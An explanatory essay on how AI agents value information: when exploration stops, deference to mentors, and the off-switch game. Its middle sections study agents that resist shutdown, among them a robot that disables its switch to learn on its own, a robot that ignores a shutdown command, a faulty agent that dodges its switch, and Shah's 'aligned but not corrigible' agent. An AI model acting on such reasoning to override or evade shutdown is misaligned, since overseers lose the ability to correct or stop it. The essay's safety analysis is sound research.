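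The first tea-or-coffee question yields about 12,500 times as much information as the safety test, but improves only the choice of a drink. An agent that ranked experiments by information alone would ask about the drink first. With η set to 1 and gains measured in bits, Inq would choose the safety test on only about one step in 47,000. Cohen's expected information gain explains an agent's caution better than uncertainty does, but it leaves out the stakes. An agent that calculates the value of information would run the test before acting.

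If the stakes are limited, information that shrinks towards zero must eventually lose its value too. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality implies that an experiment with an expected gain of I bits is worth at most about

1.18 × R × √I

where R is the difference between the best and worst possible payoffs. If R is 1, an experiment that yields 0.01 bits cannot be worth more than about 0.12. This helps explain how Inq can approach the best possible reward while exploring only for information, since its rewards always lie between 0 and 1. But if R is a billion, even 0.00002 bits could be worth up to about 5 million as far as this formula can show. The agent would have to look at the decision itself to find out that the test is worth 1,000.

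### Why an ideal agent can stop before it knows the truth

An agent that maximises expected value may stop learning long before the entropy of its beliefs reaches zero. The economist Michael Rothschild showed this in 1974 for a shop that tries two prices without knowing how customers will respond. Even if the shop experiments optimally, it may settle permanently on the worse price.

The same can happen to the robot. Suppose it knows that tea pleases the woman on 60% of days. Coffee pleases her on either 90% or 30% of days, and the robot considers these equally likely. It can learn about coffee only by serving it, and it discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.9 per day. The robot should serve coffee on the first day, since she may like it much more than tea. But if the first cup disappoints her, the probability that coffee pleases her on 90% of days falls to 12.5%. The robot should then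 serve tea from that point on, because the expected loss from serving another cup of coffee is larger than the expected benefit of what it would learn.

If she is a coffee lover, her first cup disappoints her 10% of the time. When that happens, the robot serves her tea forever, although coffee would please her 50% more often. It starts with 1 bit to learn and stops learning with 0.54 bits of uncertainty left. A more patient robot would keep trying coffee after more bad cups, but with any fixed discount factor below 1, a long enough run of them would make it stop. Stopping doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because trying coffee means giving up a cup of tea.

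Cohen and colleagues (2020) give an example in which an agent stops exploring even though the other action may give a higher reward forever. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 at every step after that. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the date never coming and spreads the rest over all possible dates, with earlier ones more likely. Its discount factor is 0.9. At the first step, there is a 25% chance that the second action already gives 1. Trying it once is worth 0.5875 per step on average (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5), compared with 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent should explore.

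Now suppose the agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing. The chance that the date will ever come falls to 1 in 103. Even if the agent assumes that the next try would succeed whenever success is possible, that try is worth at most about 0.455, so the agent should stick with the safe action, which is worth 0.5. It will then never learn whether the other action would have given twice the reward.

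AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, starts with a prior over all computable environments and always takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs. Cohen and colleagues cite earlier proofs that AIXI, too, may stop exploring and does not always approach the best possible performance. They think stopping can be reasonable, since exploration can be dangerous.

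Their main theorem shows what an agent risks if it never stops experimenting. The theorem assumes that the true environment never offers an endless run of nearly maximal rewards. An agent like Inq, which is guaranteed to approach the best possible performance everywhere, must then keep trying every course of action that it repeatedly has a chance to try. However often a course of action has failed, some computable environment fits all the evidence so far and would give maximal rewards forever after one more attempt. The agent's guarantee covers that environment too, so it has to make the attempt. As a result, any given event eventually either happens or becomes impossible for the agent to bring about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it can no longer destroy itself.

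For a household robot, the event could be losing the woman's letters. A robot with this guarantee would sooner or later recycle them, unless someone put them permanently out of reach. One of the paper's authors had a similar thought as a child. He wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question.

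### Leaving the exploration to a mentor

An agent can avoid some of these dangers by letting someone else choose its experiments. The 2020 paper describes an agent called Mentee, which explores only by handing control to a mentor, who could be a person. The rest of the time, it takes the action with the highest expected reward. It is uncertain about both the environment and how the mentor behaves, and it is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more about either.

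The entropy argument applies again. The probability that Mentee defers to the mentor goes to zero if Mentee's prior has finite entropy and includes both the environment and the mentor's way of acting, and if the horizon is bounded. In the long run, Mentee's expected reward then at least matches the mentor's and may exceed it.

Cohen and colleagues tested an approximation of Mentee on 10 × 10 grids containing traps that gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 simulations, Mentee earned more than its mentor while deferring to the mentor on about 7% of steps. It also earned more than Inq and the two other agents from the earlier tests, which all explored until they fell into traps. Much of Mentee's advantage over those three agents came from the mentor's knowledge of the traps, because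 the three had no help.

The 2021 paper's agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), works in episodes and tries to maximise reward only within the current one. Before each episode it calculates G, the amount it expects to learn if a human mentor chooses all the actions, and it hands the episode to the mentor with probability p = min{1, η × G}. It gains this information only if it hands over, so on average it learns p × G, which is at least p²/η. Since the total it can learn is finite, the expected sum of p² over all episodes must also be finite. Cohen and colleagues show that this sum is at most η times the prior's entropy, divided by the prior probabilities of the true environment and the mentor's true way of acting.

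This still allows the agent to ask for help an unlimited number of times. For example, if p were 1/i^0.6 in episode i, its squares would have a finite sum, but BoMAI would ask for help about 38 times in the first thousand episodes and about 626 times in the first million. Cohen and colleagues suggest that, because requests would become rare, one mentor could serve many copies of the agent. People could also dismiss the mentor once they were satisfied, though they would lose the guarantee of further improvement.

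A low rate of requests doesn't show exactly how accurate the agent's beliefs are. In the proof for BoMAI, the size of the remaining errors depends on how much probability the agent gives to the truth, which the agent can't know. The agent can also make dangerous mistakes when it acts without the mentor, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge for Mentee, because it may generalise badly from what it has seen.

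The mentor's habits also limit what such an agent learns. If the mentor always serves the woman tea, handing control to the mentor gives the robot no evidence about whether she would enjoy coffee more. The robot can ask for help less and less while still not knowing which she prefers.

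## An agent deciding whether to let people switch it off

Mentee and BoMAI hand over control because their designers gave them a rule for doing so. An agent that does whatever it expects to be best for a person needs another reason to let her stop it. One possible reason is that she knows what she wants and the agent doesn't, so it can learn from her decision to stop it. If that is the agent's only reason, the reason should weaken as the agent learns what she wants.

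### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this decision as a game between a robot and a person. The robot wants to do what is best for her, but only she knows what its plan is worth. It can carry out the plan without giving her a chance to object, switch itself off, or defer to her, which means proposing the plan and accepting her decision to allow it or switch the robot off. Switching the robot off has a value of 0, whoever does it.

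Suppose the household robot is thinking of digging up an overgrown flower bed to plant vegetables. As in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), the plan is good with probability p and bad otherwise. Let p be 0.6, and let a good plan be worth 10 and a bad one −10. Digging straight away is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot proposes the plan first, the woman approves it if she wants vegetables and switches the robot off if she loves the flowers. Deferring to her is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, which is 4 more than digging straight away.

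The table shows how this changes as the robot becomes surer of its plan. The last column assumes she makes the wrong decision 10% of the time.

| Probability that the plan is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring if she never errs | Added by deferring if she never errs | Added by deferring if she errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
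| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.9 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a person who never errs cannot make the robot worse off by its own estimate. If U is the value of the plan, deferring adds

min{ P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0] }

The gain from deferring equals the benefit the robot would expect to lose by switching itself off or the harm it would expect to do by going ahead regardless, whichever is smaller. With p at 0.6, these are 6 and 4, so the gain is 4. Deferring adds something as long as the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad, however confident it is.

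Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this result to Good's theorem that free information never hurts an ideal agent. The robot learns from the woman's decision whether the plan is good or bad, and it benefits from that information by obeying her. A random interruption provides no such benefit. If a cat walks over the switch half the time, waiting to see what the cat does cuts the plan's expected value from 2 to 1, so the robot would rather keep the cat away.

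Learning usually reduces how much the robot gains by deferring to the human. Free evidence cannot lower the expected value of the robot's best choice without her, and it leaves the expected value of deferring unchanged, so on average the gap between them stays the same or shrinks. A single surprising observation can still widen the gap. If the robot was 95% sure of its plan and then saw her watering the flowers, its confidence might fall to 60%, and deferring would add 4 instead of 0.5.

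The value of deferring can fall steeply as the robot becomes less uncertain. If its beliefs about U follow a bell curve with a mean of 1, deferring adds about 0.40 when the standard deviation is 2, 0.08 when it is 1, and 0.004 when it is 0.5. If the mean stays at 1 and the standard deviation shrinks in proportion to 1/√n after n observations, the value of deferring falls roughly exponentially with n, much like the value of repeating the tea-or-coffee question.

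### A person who makes mistakes

If the woman never errs, the robot loses nothing by deferring to her, even when it is certain of its plan. But if she has a 10% chance of error, deferring is worth 10p − 1 and acting is worth 20p − 10, so deferring is better only if p is below 0.9. When a good plan gains as much as a bad one loses, a robot that would otherwise go ahead should defer only if she is more likely than it is to judge the plan correctly.

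The robot may reach that point quickly. If p starts at 0.6 and the robot gets independent clues that are each 80% reliable, two clues in favour of vegetables raise p to 0.96, and the robot then digs without asking.

Sometimes people would want an agent not to let itself be switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car should know that its passenger wants to arrive safely, and a toddler can't judge its driving, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

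Higher stakes can keep the robot deferring for longer. If destroying the flowers would cost the woman 1,000 instead of 10, deferring is better than acting until the robot is about 99.9% sure of the plan, even though she errs 10% of the time. (If it is less than about 92% sure, it should drop the plan without asking, because she might approve it by mistake.)

People probably also make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a person who usually gets important decisions right but is close to guessing when the plan makes little difference to her. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, deferring adds

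σ² × S − |μ| × C

where S is how steeply, on average, her chance of approving the plan rises with its value, and C is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what her interventions would cost if they were random, like the cat's. The first is what the robot gains because they depend on what she wants. Learning shrinks σ, which reduces the gain from deferring.

Designers might try to keep a robot deferential by making it permanently unsure, but this would make it less useful. If a robot with good reason to be 95% sure acted as if it were only 60% sure, it would defer to the woman who errs 10% of the time and earn 8.5 per plan when it could have earned 9. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot produced the most value when it was exactly as uncertain as the evidence justified. Making it more deferential reduced that value more when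 it had more actions to choose from.

Overconfidence can do more harm than excessive doubt. Suppose the robot's plans turn out well only half the time when it is 95% sure of them. Acting on those plans is then worth 0 on average, and deferring would be worth 4, but the robot still goes ahead without asking. It assigns less value to deferring as its uncertainty falls, whether or not its confidence is justified.

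### Listening without obeying

The table includes negative values because an agent that defers has to do what the person decides, whereas an agent that only learns something can still choose any action afterwards. Neth (2025) uses this difference in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* to explain the apparent conflict with Good's theorem.

Suppose the robot is 95% sure that its plan to dig is good and thinks the woman errs 10% of the time. If she switches it off, its probability that the plan is good falls only to about 0.68, so it would still expect digging to be worth about 3.6. Hearing her answer is therefore worth nothing to the robot, since it would dig either way, and obeying her would lower the expected value by 0.5. An agent can thus have no objection to listening to people and still have a reason not to let them stop it.

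Neth adapts an example of Stuart Russell's in which Rob, an AI assistant, is thinking of booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking Alice and obeying her answer is worth 40.5 on average if she always answers correctly. But if the answer he gets is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better to book without asking. The answer could be wrong because Rob mishears Alice, she is deceiving herself, or she has a strategic reason to mislead him.

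The 1.2% figure depends on Alice being as likely to turn down a hotel she would love as one she would barely enjoy. Suppose her errors instead follow Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, and she wrongly turns down a hotel worth 5 to her 27% of the time but almost never turns down one worth 50. She then gives the wrong answer about 6% of the time overall, yet asking still adds about 0.19. So which hotels she gets wrong can matter more than how often she is wrong. But Neth's general conclusion still holds. If there is any fixed chance of a misleading answer, a sufficiently confident robot will not defer.

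Neth accepts that Rob is right not to defer if Alice's answer is less reliable than his own judgement, provided his prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game was meant to show that people could stop a robot without first specifying its goals perfectly. If Rob's deference depends on his prior, designers have to get the prior right instead, which is presumably just as hard. Telling Rob that people never give misleading answers wouldn't be a good solution either, because he needs an accurate picture of human psychology for many other tasks.

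Neth also argues that some agents may not value learning at all. Besides agents with imprecise beliefs, he points to agents that give extra weight to worst cases. These agents sometimes turn down free information because it might mislead them. Designers might have good reasons to build such agents, since many people are cautious in the same way. Real systems are also unlikely to meet the theorem's condition about Bayes' rule, because exact updating generally takes too much computation.

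These arguments show that deference can fail, but not how often it will. Neth replies that misleading answers are common and that nobody has given good reason to think deference would rarely fail. Even one failure could cause irreversible harm. He sees a dilemma for anyone trying to prove that AI systems will defer, because assumptions strong enough for a proof may not hold for real systems, and weaker ones may not be enough to prove anything useful.

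*Human Control* (2023) proves that an assistance-game agent will shut down when it should under four strong assumptions, including that the person never requests shutdown unnecessarily and that the agent knows what the person has observed. In a real garden, the woman might reach for the switch because she has noticed a bird's nest that the robot has missed. The proof doesn't cover that case, where the switch would be especially useful.

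### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn what the plan is worth only by waiting for the woman's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this as an important limitation. A robot with other sources of information might prefer to disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide for itself. Critics start from this possibility when they raise the objection about fully updated deference.

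*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) traces the objection to AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its example is an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI has a reason to listen to people only until somebody tells it that the colour is red, even though nobody wanted the paperclips.

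The argument also applies before the agent has finished learning. Suppose the household robot is 60% sure about the vegetables and expects its later work to be worth 20 to the woman. If it proposes the plan, there is a 40% chance that she will switch it off for good, so deferring is worth 6 + 0.6 × 20 = 18. Now suppose it could instead stay on regardless of her wishes, watch her for a week, and find out for certain what she thinks of the flowers. If the delay reduces the value by 1, this is worth 6 − 1 + 20 = 25. The robot still needs to learn what she wants, but it can do so without letting her switch it off.

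The switch in this example gives the woman only two choices. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* shows that this limit can give a robot a reason to ignore a shutdown command. The post extends the off-switch game to 100 rounds and gives the robot one harmful action and one useful one. If the robot proposes the harmful action and the person tells it to shut down, the robot does better by staying on, doing nothing for a round and then proposing the useful action. The problem disappears if the person can also say "wait", meaning "don't do that, but stay on". In the garden, a "wait" option makes proposing the plan worth 6 + 20 = 26, which is better than watching for a week. If the woman could say "wait" but still chose "off", a robot that trusted her judgement would conclude that its later work wouldn't help her either.

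A "wait" option prevents the robot from losing its future work over a single bad plan. But it doesn't make the woman's judgement more reliable than the robot's, so a robot that has learned enough may still overrule her. And if the robot can learn the same thing more easily in another way, the option gives it no reason to ask her.

If a designer instead made the agent believe that it can't learn people's preferences by watching them, the agent would have no reason to treat the switch differently from a random interruption. The agent defers because it thinks that what people do, including switching it off, depends on what they want, and an agent that believes this can learn from their other behaviour too.

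Russell, founder of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, responded to the objection in an exchange reported in the 2022 post. He argued that an agent with more to learn will act cautiously, ask permission and observe more, and that if continuing to observe might itself do harm, the agent has a reason to ask about that too. Yudkowsky replied that an agent stops exploring when it no longer expects to find evidence that would settle its remaining uncertainty. He argued that the agent can foresee reaching this point, so it has a reason to protect itself in advance.

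Russell's reply works as long as the agent trusts people's judgement over its own about whether it should keep observing. If the agent is 99% sure that another week of observing is harmless, and the possible gain and loss are equally large, it has no reason to defer to someone who errs 10% of the time.

### Is it a problem if the agent is right?

Some researchers reply that the real problem is misspecification, meaning an error in the agent's assumptions. Suppose the robot's prior includes the woman's true preferences and the robot correctly understands how her behaviour depends on them. Once it has learned everything it can, it should have a good idea of what she wants. If it then judges that shutting down would be bad for her, it is probably right. A commenter on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* similarly argues that irrational people cause little trouble as long as the robot knows exactly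 how they are irrational, and that full updating becomes a problem when that knowledge or the prior is wrong.

In the exchange with Yudkowsky, Russell objected that the paperclip example assumes a prior that gives zero probability to people wanting anything but paperclips. He also considered an agent whose learned goal is slightly wrong, so that people get at least 99.9% of the value the right goal would have given them. They would probably still be much better off than if they had relied on their own efforts. This is true, but he measures the error by how good the result is. A goal could match what people want in nearly every familiar situation and still lead to terrible results when a powerful agent pursues it in a new one.

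Yudkowsky expects the more serious kind of error. He thinks any learning rule we currently know how to write down would leave an agent with an average goal far from what people value, even after it had seen all the evidence worth collecting. The 2022 post concludes that the disagreement depends mainly on whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of people's preferences that can no longer be corrected.

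Another view is that designers must still specify a learning process that ends in the right place, even if the agent is uncertain about human preferences. Many researchers hoped the process wouldn't have to be perfect, because people could switch off an AI that had learned the wrong thing. Uncertainty can't provide that safeguard indefinitely, because it disappears as the agent learns. It may still be a useful stopgap if the agent is a long way from having learned all it can.

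Shah finds the problem of fully updated deference less worrying. In a comment on michaelcohen's post, he gives other reasons for rejecting reliance on uncertainty, including his doubts about the prior. If those difficulties went away, he would be content with an agent that maximised expected value, even though it would prevent people from shutting it down. Such an agent would be "aligned but not corrigible", meaning it would do what people wanted but would not let them correct it.

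Shah's position is reasonable for an agent that people know to be well specified. But they would have to know this without being able to test it by stopping the agent. If a robot refuses to stop, people might not be able to tell whether it refuses because it understands the woman perfectly or because it has misunderstood her.

### Errors the agent cannot notice

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a single programming error can remove an agent's reason to obey. In his game, an agent can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 if a parameter θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The two values of θ are equally likely, and only the person knows which is correct. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has got a sign wrong, in which case the agent believes the risky action is worth 54 when θ is 1.

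The faulty agent thinks the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, and prefers it to the safe action in both cases. Nothing the person tells it about θ can change its decision, so her advice has no information value for it. In 5% of cases the agent is faulty and θ is 1, and she loses 50. This lowers the expected value of the game by 2.5. She can never gain more than 2, so she would do better not to use the agent.

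An off switch that the agent can ignore doesn't help. The faulty agent expects 2 or 54 from continuing and 0 from shutting down, so it continues. Carey then considers an agent whose code forces it to shut down when told to. The person can recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the agent starts on the risky one. The person gets 1 when the agent works properly and 0 when it is faulty, for an average of 0.9.

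Even the forced shutdown fails if the faulty agent can avoid situations where the switch would work. Carey considers two changes to the agent's rewards that might prevent this. One is a large reward for shutting down, but this makes a working agent shut down too, so the person gets no use from the agent. The other makes the agent indifferent to shutdown by giving it as much reward for shutting down as it would expect from continuing. In Carey's simple version, this works if avoiding the switch slightly lowers the agent's reward and fails if avoiding it slightly raises the reward.

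The theorems about deference do not apply to these cases because they assume that the agent has the correct probabilities. More evidence may not help, since a faulty agent may misinterpret all of it in the same way. Carey examines a safeguard proposed by Smitha Milli and colleagues, in which an agent follows a person's instructions for a trial period and then checks how well its model predicts them. The agent acts independently only if the predictions are accurate. Suppose the household robot can't tell decaffeinated coffee from regular coffee, and the woman always chooses decaffeinated. The robot predicts "coffee" every time, passes the check perfectly, and serves her regular coffee from then on.

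*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate about whether this kind of disobedience is a feature, as Milli and colleagues argued, or a bug, as Carey did. The payoffs in the off-switch game support both sides. Suppose a robot is 95% sure that its plans are good, and the person overseeing it errs 10% of the time. If the robot's confidence is justified, it gains an average of 0.5 per plan by overruling the person. If its plans are good only half the time, it loses an average of 4 per plan. The robot makes the same calculation in both cases, so it can't tell from that calculation whether its confidence is justified.

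### Deference that does not depend on learning

If an agent defers only because it can learn from people's decisions, it will stop deferring once those decisions are no more useful than its own judgement and any evidence it can get more easily. To keep an off switch working after that, designers need to give the agent another reason to accept shutdown, or prevent it from making the decision.

Carey favours a small shutdown module that can override everything else the agent does. Its code should be simple enough for people to verify, and it should keep working even if the agent's prior, its goals or its way of classifying actions are wrong. The agent should have no incentive to remove or damage the module, and a small incentive to keep it. Carey thinks such a system could fit within the assistance-game framework, but his paper doesn't provide one.

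In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi makes deference a goal in itself. The agent has separate goals for deferring to people, preserving their access to the switch, telling the truth, having little impact and doing its task. Nayebi weights these goals so that success at the task cannot make up for a failure to defer. The agent therefore has a reason to obey even if it has nothing left to learn about what people want. Nayebi claims this is the first complete formal solution to the off-switch game, with guarantees that extend to several steps and to agents that observe only part of their environment. Designers would still have to specify the deference goal correctly, though this may be easier than specifying everything people want.

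They would also have to decide when an agent should defer. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* describes a robot that asks whether it should shut down before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. It would probably never do anything its owner objected to, but it would be too annoying to use. Breaking plans into small steps may not help people judge them safely either. A commenter points out that people could approve every bit an AI sends over the internet without understanding what the whole message would do.

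*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) defines the goal relative to particular circumstances, because people may want an agent to respond differently to shutdown requests in different situations. For example, a self-driving car should probably ignore a toddler who tells it to stop on a motorway but obey an adult who has seen smoke from the engine. The right response is less clear if the adult has seen nothing wrong, can't explain why she wants to stop, and the car is 99% sure that she is mistaken. The paper also drops an earlier requirement that agents never cause people to request a shutdown, since an agent that is about to cause a catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage one.

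## An assistant that pays for help while it works

In the tea-or-coffee example, the robot asked all its questions on the first morning and then served drinks for the remaining days, but most assistants have to learn while they work. In every round they must decide what to do and whether to get help first. Getting help can have several downsides. A question takes up the person's time. If she is at work and can't reply until the evening, the robot also has to wait all afternoon for an answer that takes her only a few seconds to give. And if the robot serves a dish to learn about her tastes and she hates it, her dinner is spoiled.

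Researchers usually measure such an agent's performance by its regret, the total value it loses compared with an agent that knew the person's preferences from the start. How fast regret grows depends on which of these costs the agent faces.

### Paying to see the reward

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent sees its reward after every action. In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) study an agent that earns a reward every time but sees it only if it accepts a fixed penalty. Suppose the household robot cooks one of two curries each night and can find out how much the woman enjoyed it only by interrupting her evening. Its regret includes the penalties for interrupting her as well as the enjoyment she loses whenever it cooks the worse curry.

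If the robot knows how many nights it will serve her, the best plan is to ask for a while and then stop for good. When it skips a question, it learns nothing that night, so the next night it knows as much as before but has one night fewer in which to use an answer. If asking wasn't worthwhile before, it isn't now. This argument holds only if the price of a question and her tastes stay fixed, and the robot gets no evidence about her tastes without paying for it.

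The robot needs more ratings to learn which curry she prefers when she likes the two almost equally. If she prefers one by Δ on average and her ratings are noisy, it needs about 1/Δ² ratings. When ratings are free, she loses only some enjoyment on the nights when the robot cooks the worse curry while learning. That loss is about Δ × 1/Δ², or 1/Δ. If the robot never learned, she could lose ΔT over T nights. The worst case is a gap of about 1/√T, where both losses are about √T.

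If each rating costs c, the robot pays about c/Δ² to learn, even when the choice matters little. The worst-case loss is then about c^(1/3) × T^(2/3). Ignoring constant factors, that is about 460 over 10,000 nights at a price of 1, compared with 100 when ratings are free. Krueger and colleagues get the same two growth rates from an existing classification of learning problems.

The worst case assumes that the gap is the size that is hardest for the given horizon. In the earlier tea example, every gap was equally likely, and the number of tastings worth running still grew with the square root of the horizon. An agent that asks about √T questions in T rounds asks 100 in 10,000 rounds and 10,000 in 100 million, so the share of rounds in which it asks falls from 1% to 0.01% even as the total grows. The person is interrupted less and less often if the extra rounds come from longer service, but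 if they come from running thousands of copies of the assistant at once, somebody has to answer many more questions in the same time.

Finding the best moment to stop is hard because exact planning over n rounds, with K options and yes-or-no rewards, involves on the order of n^(2K) cases, or 10^16 for two curries and 10,000 nights. A rule that looks only one question ahead tends to stop too early, as in the earlier examples. Krueger and colleagues propose estimating how many ratings in a row it would take for the second-best option to catch up with the best. The agent keeps paying for ratings while that many would cost less than a set multiple of the regret it expects from committing now. In simulations with 10,000 rounds, this rule did not quite beat the best alternative at either of two prices, but it was less sensitive to the price than its rivals. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo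 Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) develops the approach further by relating it to planning over an agent's possible future beliefs.

Some rewards are not worth asking about even if the agent knows nothing about them. In one of Krueger and colleagues' test environments, the agent walks down a corridor that forks at the end. It has to pass through the corridor, so only the rewards in the last two squares are worth asking about. Methods based on the value of information did well there because they skipped the unavoidable squares. In another environment, they asked too much and did worse than a method that used simulation to decide how many questions to ask. Never asking did remarkably well in that environment when the penalty for asking was high.

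Krueger and colleagues assume that the agent gets its answer immediately. They note that keeping a person on call is costly, and that an agent that acts much faster than people can't get immediate answers. Delay also changes how an agent should ask. If each reply takes a day, a robot that needs up to seven replies can send all seven questions together and wait one day, or ask them one at a time, which may take a week but lets it stop early if the first few replies agree. Asking one at a time is better if saving the woman's time matters more than finishing sooner.

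### The bandit alignment problem

An assistant may also be unsure what its own actions will do. In *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling*, Jeon and Van Roy (2024) study an agent that has to learn about the world and a person at the same time. They call this the bandit alignment problem, after the "multi-armed bandit", a standard model of choosing repeatedly among options with unknown rewards.

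Suppose the robot has 16 recipes. Each recipe comes out either hot or mild, and the robot doesn't know the probability φ that it comes out hot. The robot also doesn't know the woman's preference for each recipe, which is a number θ between 0 and 1. The dish is worth θ to her if it comes out hot and 1 − θ if mild. A recipe with a θ of 0.8 that comes out hot 90% of the time is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 on average. At the start, the robot considers every value of φ and θ equally likely.

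Each evening the robot either cooks one recipe or asks about one. If it cooks, it sees whether the dish came out hot but never how much she enjoyed it. If it asks, she replies "hot" with probability θ. Asking has a reward of −1 and takes up the whole evening, so she gets no dinner. If the best recipe is worth 0.8, each question adds 1.8 to the robot's regret, with 1 for her trouble and 0.8 for the missed dinner.

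Jeon and Van Roy show that several common approaches have regret that grows in proportion to T, which means that the robot's average loss per evening never shrinks to zero:

- **Asking on a fixed schedule.** A robot that asks once every 100 evenings forever loses at least about T/100, even after it has learned nearly everything useful.
- **Exploring for a fixed period and then stopping.** However long the period, there is some chance that the robot settles on the wrong recipe, and it then cooks that recipe forever.
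- **Thompson sampling.** This popular method chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one. Asking has a reward of −1 and cooking never has a negative reward, so asking is never the best action and the robot never asks.

Without any answers, every recipe keeps an expected value of 0.5, however well the robot learns which ones come out hot. (Jeon and Van Roy state that Thompson sampling keeps choosing recipes uniformly at random. That isn't quite right, because a recipe that nearly always comes out hot is more likely to be the best than one that comes out hot half the time. But the average reward is 0.5 either way, so their conclusion holds.)

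The result about stopping is compatible with Krueger and colleagues' finding that the best plan is to ask for a while and then stop. Their agent knows its horizon and can choose a longer learning period when the horizon is longer, whereas Jeon and Van Roy keep the period fixed while the horizon T grows. Suppose the robot explores for τ evenings. It loses about τ while exploring, and because the errors in its estimates shrink in proportion to 1/√τ, it loses at most about T/√τ afterwards. If it sets τ to about T^(2/3), neither loss exceeds about T^(2/3), so the average loss per evening goes to zero as T grows. The objection therefore applies to training an assistant once for a fixed period and then deploying it indefinitely, which Jeon and Van Roy see as close to current practice.

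### Weighing regret against information

The rule that Jeon and Van Roy recommend is information-directed sampling, from Russo and Van Roy (2014), *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*. In each round the agent chooses its probabilities of taking each action so as to minimise

Γ = (expected regret in this round)² / (expected information gain in this round)

Γ is called the information ratio, and a low ratio means the agent gives up little reward for what it learns. The agent can always minimize the ratio by choosing at random between at most two actions.

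Suppose the robot already knows how its recipes turn out, so that only asking teaches it anything. It expects its current favourite to be worth 0.7 and expects that it could earn 0.8 if it knew her tastes. Cooking therefore has an expected regret of 0.1, and asking adds another 1.7. If the robot asks with probability q and the answer yields g bits, the ratio is

(0.1 + 1.7q)² / (g × q)

This ratio is lowest when 1.7q = 0.1, so the robot should ask on about one evening in 17. Once it has learned enough to reduce the expected regret of cooking to 0.01, it should ask on about one evening in 179. It asks less because it has less to gain, without anyone having to set a schedule. Without the square, the ratio would always be lowest if the robot asked every evening.

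The randomness matters too. If the robot used a fixed rule that depended only on its beliefs, it would never ask again after the first time it chose to cook, because cooking would teach it nothing about her tastes and its beliefs would stay the same. Krueger and colleagues' agent can stop asking for good because it knows how much time is left, but an agent with no known last day has to keep some chance of asking.

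Russo and Van Roy count only information about which action is best. They warn against counting everything, with the example of a shop that can show a customer all its products at once. Showing everything is always best, because she can pick her favourite. But a shop that valued any information about her tastes might hide her favourite to learn what she likes second best. Jeon and Van Roy's version counts all information about φ and θ, including details of recipes that the robot will probably never cook again.

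For this version, Jeon and Van Roy prove that regret grows no faster than about T^(3/4). This bound is weaker than the T^(2/3) from the rough calculation above, but their rule can be used without knowing the horizon. The bound also has large constants. With 16 recipes and 16 questions, for about the first billion evenings the bound is higher than the most the robot could lose.

The simulations are more encouraging. Over 10 random problems with 16 options, the regret of information-directed sampling grew roughly with √T, which Jeon and Van Roy conjecture is the true rate. They compared information-directed sampling with agents that explored for 3,200 or 16,000 rounds, enough to try each action 100 or 500 times. Those agents lost a lot while exploring and still often failed to find the best option. But Jeon and Van Roy didn't adjust either exploration period to the horizon, so the comparison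 doesn't show how well agents would have done with a period that suited it.

### Why finite information limits regret

The square root of T comes from the entropy limit described earlier, which says that an agent's expected information gains cannot add up to more than the entropy of its prior. Let r_t be the agent's expected regret in round t and g_t its expected information gain. By the definition of the information ratio,

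r_t = √(Γ_t × g_t)

Suppose the ratio never exceeds some fixed number Γ. The total regret is then at most √Γ times the sum of the square roots of the gains. For a given total H, that sum is largest when the information arrives evenly, with H/T in every round. It is then T × √(H/T), or √(H × T), which gives

total regret ≤ √(Γ × H × T)

Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert*, credit this bound to Russo and Van Roy. H is the entropy of the agent's beliefs about which action is best. If 16 recipes are equally likely to be the best, H is 4 bits. With a ratio of at most 1, the robot then loses at most 200 over 10,000 evenings.

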